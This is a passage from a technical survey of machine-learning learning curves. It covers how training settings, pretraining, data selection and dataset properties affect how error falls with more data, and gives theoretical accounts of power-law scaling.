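Batch size is a less obvious cause of high error on small training sets. With 256 photographs per batch, 50 passes over all of ImageNet take 250,000 updates, but 50 passes over a subset with one photograph per class take only 200. Keeping the number of passes fixed therefore gives networks on the smallest subsets over a thousand times fewer updates, and their high error may have little to do with the amount of data. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of updates. A smaller batch also helps, and the Baidu team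 found that small training sets often require one. Small batches may also make training less sensitive to a bad learning rate. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) varied the learning rate at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. With one example per batch, the loss was nearly optimal at every learning rate tested, whereas with large batches it rose sharply as the learning rate moved away from its best value.

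Poor training settings can greatly reduce accuracy on small datasets. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of five image collections with 30 to 80 images per class, including skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting. A standard network with the usual settings for large datasets, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, averaged 57.7% accuracy. Tuning only the learning rate, weight decay and batch size raised the average to 70.2%, and accuracy on handwriting rose from 48% to 70%. The best runs used batches as small as eight, learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, and weight decay of up to about 0.01. Of ten published methods designed for small datasets, only one clearly beat the tuned standard network. The team concluded that much of the field's apparent progress came from comparisons with badly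 tuned baselines.

Checking whether a network can memorise a handful of examples takes little compute and can reveal bad settings. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) reports this test on a model of plasma behaviour in fusion reactors. To memorise 16 experimental runs, the model needed a learning rate ten times that of the model it was based on, and up to 80 passes over the data. At the lower rate, a high error might have looked like the result of too little data.

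The Baidu threshold of about 25 photographs per class therefore looks high. The flower networks in the table above did much better than chance after ten photographs per class, or about 1,000 in total, whereas the Baidu networks still did no better than chance with more than 20,000. Neither team used weight decay. ImageNet has ten times as many classes and more varied photographs, which must account for some of the difference. But the Baidu figure is best read as an upper estimate of how many photographs per class a network needs to start learning on ImageNet.

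### What the usual remedies change

Remedies for overfitting make it harder for training to find rules that fit the training examples only by chance. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the oddities of single examples. It mostly protects against the rise in test loss that occurs late in training. Bornschein and colleagues regularly saw a small drop in performance around the point where training error levels off toward zero, but they could usually minimise it by enlarging the network and tuning the learning rate. Early stopping also normally requires a validation set, which leaves even fewer examples for training when data is scarce. Zhang and colleagues proposed a substitute that uses only the training data. It measures how much the change in the network's outputs depends on which random batch is used for the next update. This quantity moved opposite to test accuracy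 during training, so its minimum can mark the stopping point.

Weight decay favours smoother rules and limits confidence, because very confident answers require large scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a coefficient for the damage done by repeating the same text, and finds that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces this coefficient by about 70%. With 250 million tokens of unique text, however, the stronger setting gave a higher loss when training used fewer than about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, and a lower loss beyond that.

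Augmentation stops rules based on incidental position or orientation from fitting the training images. It works only if the altered image keeps its correct label. Brigato and colleagues flipped bird photographs left to right but not handwriting, because mirrored script is not ordinary script.

Ensembles average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts, so some of their individual errors cancel. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles did best when their members were trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data, which made each member overfit more on its own.

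Few studies measure how far a remedy moves the edge of the small-data region, rather than how much accuracy it adds at one dataset size. Kim and colleagues come closest, estimating that stronger weight decay, larger models and ensembles together matched the standard recipe's result with 5.17 times less text.

For images, two of the studies above allow a rough estimate of how much extra data the remedies are worth, because both used the same 5,994 bird photographs. ResNet-101 reached 30% accuracy without augmentation or weight decay. A ResNet-50 with augmentation reached 53% with default settings and 71% after tuning. Between 20 and 30 photographs per species, ResNet-101's error fell with a slope of about −0.25 on log-log axes. At that slope, it would have needed about 33 times as many photographs to match the tuned network, or about six times as many at the slope of −0.5 from the aircraft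 photographs. The optimizers and training lengths also differed, so the estimate combines the effects of all these differences and doesn't isolate any single remedy.

No remedy for overfitting fully replaces more data. The plasma model overfitted strongly on 1,000 runs despite weight decay and dropout, and dropout only slowed the divergence between training and validation loss. When its developers switched to the full training set, its validation performance soon overtook that of the 1,000-run version.

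### Pretraining and small tables

A network pretrained on a million photographs has already learned edges, textures and shapes, so it needs fewer examples to find a rule based on them. Hoiem and colleagues found that pretraining on a similar kind of image nearly always beat training from scratch. The pretraining data have to match the new problem, though. The satellite images in the benchmark of Brigato and colleagues have 13 spectral bands, but a network pretrained on ordinary photographs accepts only three. In networks trained from scratch, using all 13 bands raised accuracy by 9.5% over using the three visible ones.

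The most progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on tables of numbers, through models pretrained on large collections of synthetic tables. As *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026) explains, such a model receives the labelled rows and the rows to predict as a single input and returns its predictions in one pass, with no parameter updates. It therefore cannot memorise a small table through prolonged training. When several rules fit the labelled rows, the pretraining determines which one the model's predictions follow, which helps as long as the synthetic tables resemble the real one.

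*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces one of these models, tests it on 220 tables cut down to 16 labelled rows each. Two pretrained models had the best average ranks for classification, 4.00 and 4.11. Two methods that average many decision trees followed at 4.49 and 4.91, and neural networks trained from scratch ranked 6.00 and 6.96. TabICLv2's pretraining included no tables with fewer than 300 rows. In a second test on nine tables, it averaged 51.5% accuracy with eight labelled rows, 58.6% with 16 and 65.9% with 64. Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model that received the rows as text, scored 53.6%, 54.1% and 60.6%, ahead only at eight rows.

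The same paper tests resistance to noise by replacing up to half of the training labels in six tables with random ones. TabICLv2 tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods, as one would expect of a model that does not adjust its parameters to fit each wrong label.

These models have improved quickly on larger tables as well. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. The open pretrained models did well up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals, absent from the training data. By September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that the company's own model ranked first overall and in every category of table under 100,000 rows, tied with the best competitor on grouped data. Tuned neural networks still led on the full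 grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. In October, *FTFM* (2026) reported that its model ranked first among 29 methods on the 39 smallest classification tables, ahead of the previous TabPFN version.

The advantage of pretraining should shrink with more rows, because the extra data eliminate rules that fit only by chance. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds this tendency across 14 loan-default datasets, comparing the pretrained model TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a leading tree-based method. TabPFN-3's relative gain over CatBoost was 4.4% on a table of 1,225 rows and 0.4% on one of 150,000, and the fitted trend fell by 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in rows. The scatter was wide, however, and the largest gain, 5.9%, came from a table of 100,000 rows.

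## How consistently error falls as a power law across datasets

Since 2017, researchers have measured learning curves on data from spreadsheets, plant photographs, cancer drugs and robots. Most of these curves look like power laws over the dataset sizes measured. However, the exponents vary widely, and many of the studies covered too narrow a range of sizes to rule out other shapes.

### Tables with up to ten million rows

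Rubachev and colleagues used eight prediction tasks, including cooking times, flight delays and bank fraud. For each task, they doubled the size of the training set repeatedly, and the largest had up to ten million rows. Each set contained all the rows of the smaller ones, and the test rows stayed the same. They averaged each method's results over ten random seeds. In seven tasks the test rows came from a later period than the training rows, and in the eighth, a search-engine task, they came from different queries.

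They fitted the three-constant formula to 71 curves from nine methods, a mix of decision-tree ensembles and neural networks trained from scratch. They fitted it once with a separate exponent for every curve and once with a single exponent per task, keeping a separate scale and floor for each method both times. The table gives the shared exponents. The third column, calculated from the exponent, is the share of the removable error that would remain after a thousandfold increase in data. The last column shows how much R², the share of the variation in the measured errors that the fit accounts for, dropped when all methods on a task shared one exponent.

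| Task | Shared exponent | Removable error left after 1,000× the data | Drop in R² from sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery time | −0.006 | 96% | 0.0054 |
| Search relevance | −0.040 | 76% | 0.0021 |
| Flight delay | −0.099 | 51% | 0.0031 |
| Cooking time | −0.163 | 33% | 0.0006 |
| Map routing | −0.181 | 29% | 0.0006 |
| Weather | −0.184 | 28% | 0.0017 |
| Bank fraud | −0.337 | 10% | 0.0082 |
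| Jane Street (market forecasting) | −0.340 | 10% | 0.0288 |

The same procedure gave exponents that differ by a factor of about 60. Under the shared fit, error on delivery times can fall by at most 3.7% between 10,000 and ten million rows. On Jane Street, a forecasting competition built on data from a trading firm, most of the improvement came within about the first million rows. Bank fraud has nearly the same exponent as Jane Street, but Rubachev and colleagues report no plateau there. A curve looks flat sooner if the removable part of its error is small. Market movements are mostly unpredictable, so error that more data can't remove probably makes up nearly all of the total on Jane Street.

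Jane Street is also the one task where a shared exponent fitted clearly worse. The close fits on the other seven are weaker evidence of a common exponent than they appear, because adjusting each method's scale and floor can compensate for much of the error in the exponent. In an invented example, a noise-free curve has an exponent of −0.16 and a large floor, and is measured at the same 11 sizes. Fixing the exponent at −0.10 and refitting the other two constants still gives an R² of 0.997. Sharing an exponent lowered R² by about the same 0.003 on flight delays, so the methods there could differ by several hundredths in exponent without the test revealing it. On cooking time and map routing, the exponents must agree more closely.

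More training rows did not always lower the error. Rubachev and colleagues tuned a neural network and LightGBM, a tree-based method, using validation rows that either came from the training period or resembled the later test period. The choice made little difference on small training sets. When the validation rows resembled the test period, error on the later rows generally fell or levelled off as the training set grew. When they came from the training period, however, adding data at around a million rows and above could improve predictions for that period and worsen them for the later one. The neural network showed this most clearly on weather, flight delays and cooking time, while LightGBM usually showed smaller gains or a mild deterioration.

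Pretrained models' learning curves differed in shape. TabPFN-3.5 and NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular benefited more consistently from extra rows than TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 did, up to the practical limit of about a million rows. Extra rows could also make pretrained models worse. One experiment limited the training rows to flights from March to December 2020 and tested on flights from 2024. Adding between 5,000 and 40,000 rows from 2023 to TabPFN-3.5's input helped it a great deal, but then adding more rows from 2020 hurt it. A neural network that used the 2023 rows only for tuning was generally more stable.

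### Image collections

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, combined 19 network designs with five image collections to see whether the data or the network determines the slope. Four collections hold small greyscale images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing, and the fifth, CIFAR-10, holds small colour photographs. Valle-Pérez and Louis merged the classes of each collection into two groups, trained every network until it made no mistakes on its training images, and fitted a straight line to each learning curve on log-log axes, with no term for an error floor.

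Different networks had similar exponents on the same dataset, except for the fully connected network on the digits and the Japanese characters. This is a simple design with no built-in information about how pixels are arranged. The researchers could not explain the exception, but a separately calculated theoretical upper limit on the error deviated in the same way, so it is unlikely to be a measurement accident. Some smaller differences between designs on the same dataset were also statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, the curves bent away from a straight line when the networks trained on batches of 32 images, but were straighter with batches of 256. Training settings can therefore cause a bend, as the Baidu team had argued about its own curves.

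Even within image classification, the exponent can differ a lot between datasets. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports an exponent of −0.62 for the error rate and −0.58 for cross-entropy. At −0.62, doubling the data cuts the error by 35%, compared with 19% for the Baidu networks on ImageNet. The paper suggests that the plant classes vary less than ImageNet's and that the single-coloured backgrounds contain little noise. The estimate covers only 900 to 9,000 images, and the curve did not follow a power law below 900.

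### Cancer drugs

In the medical example, all three regions appear on one curve. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2020) uses four collections of laboratory tests. Each data point pairs a cancer cell line with a drug, and the target is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how many cells survive across a range of doses. The inputs are the activity of 976 genes in the cells and 1,613 chemical properties of the drug.

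They first trained an ensemble of decision trees with the software's default settings, at 50 training-set sizes and on 20 random splits of each collection. The plots were flat and widely scattered at first, then declined in a straight line and levelled off. According to the fitted curves, doubling the full training set would lower the error by about 1% at most.

The plateau came mostly from the default settings, not from irreducible error. On the largest collection, the same kind of model with tuned settings had 41% less error on the same data, and a neural network with separate input branches for the cells and the drugs had 42% less. The fitted curves of these better models predicted that doubling the data would cut their error by another 4% to 15%, but a team that saw only the default model's curve might have stopped collecting data.

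The fits to the tuned models and neural networks all had an R² above 0.99, but this is weak evidence about the shape of the curves. Partin and colleagues removed the small-data points by eye, and the remaining sizes covered only a four- to sevenfold range. A formula with three free constants will fit almost any smooth decline over such a short range. The forecasts are also for a fairly easy kind of prediction, because the random splits put the same drugs and cell lines in both the training and test sets. A curve for drugs the model had never seen could look quite different.

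### What counts as an example

Those repeated drugs raise the question of what the horizontal axis should count. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned tasks by copying human demonstrations. Their shortfall from a perfect score in new surroundings or with new objects fell roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, and likewise in the number of training objects. With both numbers fixed, there was no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. A hundredth demonstration with the same mug in the same kitchen adds little to the first 99. The fits include no error floor because six data points were judged too few to estimate one.

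The exponent can also depend on model size when each curve comes from a single network. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) trained networks to estimate three parameters of magnetic systems, and the error followed a power law most clearly up to 28,672 examples. For one parameter, the exponent steepened steadily with the logarithm of the network's size, but the pattern was less pronounced for the other two. Some of this steepening may come from the smaller networks approaching their error floors, which flattens the line fitted to their errors.

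| Study | Data | Training-set sizes | Exponent | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubachev and colleagues | 8 large tables | 10,000 to about 10 million rows | −0.006 to −0.34, with a floor | Jane Street flat from about a million rows; error can rise on shifted data |
| Valle-Pérez and Louis | 5 image collections, 19 designs | Include 4,000 to 15,000 images | Clusters by collection, no floor | Fully connected networks; CIFAR-10 with small batches |
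| Hoiem and colleagues | Photographs of objects and places | 25 to 400 per class, up to 1,600 for places | Mostly −0.2 to −0.7, with a floor | Fitted exponents are unstable |
| *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* | Plant photographs | 900 to 9,000 | −0.62 (mistakes), −0.58 (cross-entropy) | No power law below 900 |
| Partin and colleagues | 4 drug-response collections | 20,000 to 675,000 | Slope of −0.06 to −0.24 at the right-hand end, tuned models and neural networks | Default trees flattened early |
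| *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* | Magnetic systems | Clearest up to 28,672 | Steeper for larger networks | Weaker link to network size for two of three parameters |
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Robot demonstrations | 6 sizes | Power law in environments and in objects | No clear power law in demonstrations |

The slopes for drug response are calculated from the predicted effect of doubling the data, and describe total error, floor included.

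### Power law or logarithm

The best-known challenge to the power law is Sun and colleagues' 2017 description of performance as growing with the logarithm of the amount of data. Viering and Loog see little reason to believe it. They point out that mean average precision, the measure used, cannot exceed 1, whereas a logarithm grows without limit, so the logarithmic description must eventually fail. This is correct but may not matter in practice. If a model scores 0.40 and gains 0.03 with every tenfold increase in data, the logarithm would predict a score above 1 only after more than 20 further tenfold increases, and nobody will ever collect that much data.

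Over a limited range, the two formulas can be almost the same curve. A power law can be written as

n^(−b) = 1 − b·ln n + (b·ln n)²/2 − …

and if b·ln n is small, only the first two terms matter, which makes the curve a logarithm. In practical terms, a logarithm predicts the same gain from every tenfold increase in data, while a power law predicts that each gain is smaller than the last by a factor of 10^(−b). The table compares a power law with the logarithmic curve that passes through its two end points. It gives the largest gap between them as a share of the total fall in error.

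| Exponent | Each tenfold gain, relative to the one before | Largest gap over 10× the data | Largest gap over 1,000× the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 89% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| −0.15 | 71% | 4.3% | 13% |
| −0.30 | 50% | 8.6% | 24% |

If a power law with an exponent of −0.15 and a logarithm both fall from 30% to 25% error over a tenfold range of data, they differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, which the variation between random seeds could hide. With an exponent of −0.30 and a thousandfold range, the difference is easy to see. Adding a floor to the power law does not help distinguish the two, because the logarithm also has a free constant. The delivery-time curve of Rubachev and colleagues, with its exponent of −0.006, is practically a logarithm. Its fitted floor therefore has little meaning, since the data show almost no bend toward it.

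Learning curves can also follow other shapes, at least for simpler models. Viering and Loog describe a study of one decision-tree method on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of them, with an exponential with a floor fitting best on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. The study tested only how well the formulas fitted points already measured, not how well they forecast new ones. In another study they cite, neural networks had exponential curves on two artificial problems with binary inputs and power-law curves on problems with continuous inputs.

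### Whether better methods change the slope

Hestness and colleagues claimed that better designs and optimizers lower the curve without steepening it. Hoiem and colleagues examined a wider range of choices on photographs, but decided against comparing exponents directly. With only a handful of sizes, the fitted exponent, scale and floor all move together when the measurements change slightly. They used two steadier numbers instead. One is the error e at a reference size N, usually 400 photographs per class. The other, which they named data-reliance and wrote as β, describes how much the error would change with more or less data:

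error(d·N) ≈ e + (1/√d − 1)·β

With four times the data (d = 4), the error falls by about half of β, and with a quarter of the data it rises by about β. The table shows six networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Five had already been trained on ImageNet, and one started from random parameters.

| Network | Error at 400 per class | Data-reliance | Fitted exponent | Fitted floor |
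| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 27.9% | 18.2 | −0.41 | 5.7% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 18.9% | 7.3 | −0.57 | 12.5% |
| AlexNet, pretrained | 26.9% | 12.4 | −0.32 | 7.5% |
| VGG-16, pretrained | 19.1% | 9.8 | −0.38 | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 18.3% | 4.3 | −0.67 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 15.0% | 5.0 | −0.62 | 10.9% |

Pretraining cut ResNet-18's error by about a third and its data-reliance by more than half. By the formula, four times as many photographs would lower the error from 27.9% to 18.8% without pretraining, but only from 18.9% to 15.2% with it. The advantage of pretraining therefore narrows with more data and may eventually vanish. Newer designs also had lower error, and data-reliance more than halved from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

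The fitted exponents range from −0.32 to −0.67, but this does not necessarily contradict the Baidu claim. The steep exponents come with high floors and the shallow ones with low floors, and both combinations can fit nearly the same points. In their appendix, Hoiem and colleagues fitted the learning curve of one pretrained network on photographs of places with and without the largest training size. Including that size moved the exponent from −0.28 to −0.22 and the floor from 41% to 36%, but changed the estimated error at 400 photographs per class by only 0.1 points. Their fitting method also favours exponents near −0.5, the value from classical theory. The CIFAR-100 results are good evidence that pretraining and design change how much a network depends on data, but they are not enough to determine whether the true exponents differ.

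Augmentation fits the Baidu claim best. On the photographs of places, training with altered copies of n images worked about as well, at every size, as training on 1.8n images without them. If the original curve is a·n^(−b) + c, replacing n with 1.8n gives a·1.8^(−b)·n^(−b) + c. This leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged and shrinks the scale by about 14% if b is 0.25.

The choice of optimizer had a larger effect on a network trained from scratch. Of four optimizers tested with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Ranger had both the lowest error and the lowest data-reliance. The four performed similarly when the network was pretrained. Hoiem and colleagues speculate that training settings and optimization determine the exponent more than the network's design does.

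The drug-response study conflicts most clearly with the claim. Its two neural networks had nearly the same number of parameters and differed mainly in whether they took cell and drug data through one input or two. On one dataset, the fitted curves predicted that doubling the data would cut the error by 15% for the two-input network and 9% for the single-input network. On another, the predicted cuts were 5% and 7% respectively, as the two-input network's error began to level off.

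On balance, the dataset determines most of the slope. For well-trained networks of similar kinds, assuming parallel curves is a reasonable first approximation over a few tenfold increases in data. This assumption is risky for very different designs, pretrained models, or curves that are already bending. If two curves' exponents differ by 0.05, the ratio of their errors changes by about 12% with every tenfold increase in data, so a ranking based on a small subset can reverse when the methods start out close.

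### Choosing the examples instead of the model

All the curves so far use random samples. Novikov lists a clear gap between the classes and deliberately chosen training examples as conditions for an exponential learning curve, which falls far faster than a power law. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out why choosing examples could have this effect.

In a theoretical analysis, a perceptron learns to imitate another perceptron, the "teacher", which labels random inputs. With random examples, the error falls with an exponent of −1. Each new example adds less than the last, because the learner can already label most new inputs correctly. The informative ones lie close to the teacher's boundary between the two classes. A researcher could instead rank a large pool of examples by distance to the boundary and train only on the closest fraction. If that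 fraction stays fixed as the pool grows, the error at first drops exponentially, then falls with an exponent of −1 again. The exponential decline continues only if the researcher keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

This works only if the ranking is accurate. In practice, a partly trained model does the ranking, and its decision boundary is somewhat off. If it is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past that point the curve becomes a power law again. With a small pool, it is best to keep the easy examples instead, because a model that has not learned the basics gains little from borderline cases.

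In experiments with ResNets on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law, as predicted, when the pool grew and the researchers discarded more of it. The gains on ImageNet were modest. Only a few ranking methods could discard about 20% of the dataset and still match training on all of it, and the best existing one needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. The team's own method needs no labels because it groups images by similarity and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. It matched the best existing method as long as the researchers kept at least 70% to 80% of the data.

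Unlike an ordinary learning curve, these curves plot error against the number of examples kept, not the number collected. Training on 100,000 selected images may require gathering a million. Selection can save training time, and labelling costs if the ranking needs no labels, but the curves do not show that error falls faster with the total number of examples collected.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) narrowed the claim further. It argues that methods scoring examples one at a time cannot beat the power law when they keep 30% or less of the data. Heavy selection changes the mix of examples so much that the training set no longer resembles the test set. In that range, most of these methods did worse than random selection.

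Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, ask whether data selection lowers the best error a model can reach or only lets the model reach it with less data. In the three-constant formula, lowering the best error means lowering the floor c. Reaching the same error with less data could mean shrinking only the scale a, with c and the exponent unchanged, and the gain would then fade as n grows. They conclude that selection can lower the limit only if the training data differ from the target in a way that selection can correct.

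A language model with 160 million parameters was trained on seven kinds of text and evaluated by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. When the training and test data both contained equal shares of each kind, the perplexity was 19.71. Five methods for optimising the training shares ended between 19.66 and 20.17. One of them had been 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead disappeared. When the test text was of a kind missing from the training data, equal shares gave 49.2 and the five methods gave 40.2 to 41.1, and this gap had not shrunk by the end of training.

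Selecting individual passages followed the same pattern. The researchers kept 60% of five billion tokens of mathematical web text and tested a model with 1.1 billion parameters on eight sets of problems. Using all the text gave an average score of 17.2%. When the selection targeted more of the same web text, scores ranged from 14.3% to 17.5%, and no method clearly beat using all the text. When it targeted worked mathematics problems, the two methods that used the target text reached 27.1% and 31.3%, while three methods that ranked passages without using a target did no better than before.

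## Why error falls as a power law

Most measured exponents are closer to zero than the −1/2 or −1 of classical theory. The classical values apply to models with a fixed number of quantities to estimate.

### The coin and the classical exponents

Suppose someone flips a fair coin n times and estimates its bias as the share of heads. Hestness and colleagues calculated in an appendix that the expected gap between this estimate and the true value is 1/√(2πn) for large n, or about 0.4/√n. That is 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.004 after 10,000. Chance surpluses of heads and tails partly cancel, so the typical surplus grows only as √n, and dividing it by n gives an error proportional to n^(−1/2).

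If the measure is squared error, the gap is squared and the exponent goes from −1/2 to −1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that cross-entropy also gives −1, because any smooth loss is roughly a parabola near its minimum. By the central limit theorem, the same exponents apply to virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters, once the examples far outnumber the parameters. Such models therefore can't produce the shallower exponents measured in deep learning.

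Learning theory also gives these two exponents. As Novikov summarises it, the theory describes a class of models by its VC dimension h, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. With high probability, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most about a constant times √(h/n), where n is the number of training examples. If some model in the class makes no mistakes, the bound tightens to roughly h/n.

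These limits are useful only when the examples far outnumber h. With h at one million and 100,000 examples, √(h/n) is 3.2, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A deep network's capacity often exceeds its number of training examples, and on a best-fit curve the network grows with the data, so the examples may never far outnumber h. Hutter conjectured that shallow exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn.

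### Rare cases

Suppose that every example belongs to one of many separate cases, and that case k appears with probability p_k. A learner masters a case the first time it appears and never forgets it. It can then fail on a new example only if that example's case was missing from the training set. A new example belongs to case k with probability p_k, and all n training examples missed that case with probability (1 − p_k)^n. Adding up over the cases gives

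unmastered share(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

If there are K equally likely cases, the expected fraction still unmastered after n examples is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K), which falls exponentially. With 1,000 cases, about 37% remain unmastered after 1,000 examples and under 1% after 5,000.

The result changes if some cases are much rarer than others. Let p_k = C·k^(−(1+s)), where s is a positive number and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor (1 − p_k)^n is close to 0 for cases much more common than 1 in n and close to 1 for cases much rarer than that. The border between mastered and unmastered cases therefore lies where p_k = 1/n, at case number

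k* = (C·n)^(1/(1+s))

The unmastered share is roughly the total probability of all the cases beyond k*. Replacing that sum with an integral gives (C/s)·k*^(−s), and inserting k* gives

unmastered share(n) ∝ n^(−s/(1+s))

The exponent is −1/3 for s = 0.5 and −1/2 for s = 1. The line is straight on log-log axes because each doubling of the data moves the border outward by a constant factor, and the probability beyond it also shrinks by a constant factor.

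Novikov carries out the integral without the sharp border, by substituting u = C·n·k^(−(1+s)), and obtains the constant as well:

unmastered share(n) ≈ C^(1/(1+s))/(1+s) · Γ(s/(1+s)) · n^(−s/(1+s))

Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant factor. The formula gives 0.94·n^(−1/3) for s = 0.5 and 0.69·n^(−1/2) for s = 1.

| Training examples | 1,000 equal cases | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
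| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.07% | 0.9% |

When some cases are more common than others, learning starts faster because a few common cases make up much of the data, but the rare ones then keep the error from vanishing. Hutter derived the exponent in 2021 for a program that looks up cases it has seen before. Novikov (2026) derived it from a general model of how experience accumulates, and reports that studies of debugging, assembly and repair work led to the same formula.

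Hutter also showed that probabilities falling exponentially with k still give a power law, with an exponent of −1. In this model, a shallow slope therefore indicates a heavy tail of rare cases. Solving the formula for s gives 0.45 for the Baidu exponent of −0.309 on ImageNet photographs, and 0.07 for the exponent of −0.066 on word prediction.

Such a small s is plausible for text, because a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to s near 0. Hutter tested this on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the calculated learning curve reasonably well, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fitted line. The sample contains finitely many different words, so there is a limit to how rare they can be, and the sum eventually decays exponentially.

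The power law remains when labels contain errors. Hutter finds that the loss then has three parts: a floor from the noise, a classical term that falls as 1/n for squared error, and the rare-case term. The rare-case term falls more slowly than 1/n, so with enough data it makes up nearly all of the loss above the floor, and the classical term may have no visible effect on the curve.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same formula and compares it with exponents measured at five values of 1 + s. At 1 + s = 1.5, the predicted exponent is −0.333 and the measured one is −0.340. At 2.1, they are −0.524 and −0.550. All five measured slopes were steeper than predicted, by 0.015 on average. These results support the formula when the tail is known, but they are not evidence that photographs or speech have a tail of this form.

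The weakest part of the account is the learner, a lookup table that can't generalise. A network that has seen many lorries usually recognises one of an unfamiliar colour. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the power laws. A case could also be a skill instead of a single input. Novikov notes that the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023) takes this approach. In that model, networks learn discrete skills in order of how often they are needed in the training text.

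### Smoothness and dimension

Another explanation assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, so each training example also helps with the inputs around it. The error on a new input then depends on how far away the nearest training example usually is. If the inputs vary in d independent directions, that distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples. Halving it therefore takes 2^d times the data, which is four times as much in two dimensions and about a thousand times as much in ten.

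Statisticians have worked out the best rate that any method can guarantee when the function to be learned is smooth and the answers are noisy. If m measures the smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function, the squared error falls as

n^(−2m/(2m+d))

For m = 2, the exponent is −0.8 in one dimension, −0.29 in ten and −0.04 in a hundred. At −0.04, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data. An ImageNet network receives 150,528 numbers per photograph, and if they all varied independently, it would learn practically nothing. The measured slope is about −0.3, so they do not all vary independently.

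Novikov attributes the faster learning to structure in the function, since a deep network can build a complicated function out of simple ones. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, attribute it to structure in the inputs. Photographs of a lorry differ in a limited number of ways, such as angle, distance and lighting, so they occupy a small, curved region of the space of all possible pixel values. Mathematicians call such a region a manifold, and the d in the formula is its dimension, not the number of pixels.

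In the simplest version of their argument, the network fits every training example and interpolates between neighbours in nearly straight lines. The error of a straight line between two points on a smooth curve grows with the square of the gap, so a squared loss grows with the fourth power. Since the gap shrinks as n^(−1/d), the loss falls as n^(−4/d). This is close to the statisticians' rate for m = 2, n^(−4/(4+d)), where the extra 4 in the denominator comes from noise in the answers.

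Bahri and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data, which let them choose d. A randomly initialized "teacher" network labelled the inputs, and "student" networks learned from those labels. The students' exponents were close to −4/d. On standard image datasets, where the researchers had to estimate d, they described the relationship as "less clear".

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies the formula in reverse. Its chemistry models had a data exponent of −0.54, from which the paper infers that the data have an effective dimension of at least about 4/0.54, or 7.4. This calculation assumes the theory is right, so it can't be used as evidence for the theory. Testing the figure would require an independent estimate of the dimension.

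### Patterns in order of strength

The same account has a second form, which does not mention distances. Under certain conditions, a very wide network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features. Mathematicians can split the function it has to learn into separate patterns and rank them by strength, which is how much each contributes to the answers. Bahri and colleagues assume that the strength of the i-th pattern is i^(−(1+a)) for some positive number a. As a rough approximation, n examples are enough to learn the n strongest patterns. The loss is then the total strength of all the others:

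loss(n) ∝ Σ i^(−(1+a)) over i > n, which is proportional to n^(−a)

This resembles the rare-case sum, but the exponent is −a instead of −s/(1+s). The exponents differ because random examples keep repeating the common cases. With s = 1, a thousand examples reliably cover only about 25 cases, whereas in this linear model they can determine about a thousand patterns.

By a known theorem, the strengths of features with smoothness t in d dimensions must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall at that rate, a equals t/d, so more dimensions again mean a shallower curve.

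It is uncertain how far results for linear models carry over to real networks, which change their features as they train. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* questions whether they represent language modelling at all. Bahri and colleagues themselves found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

### Limited by variance or by resolution

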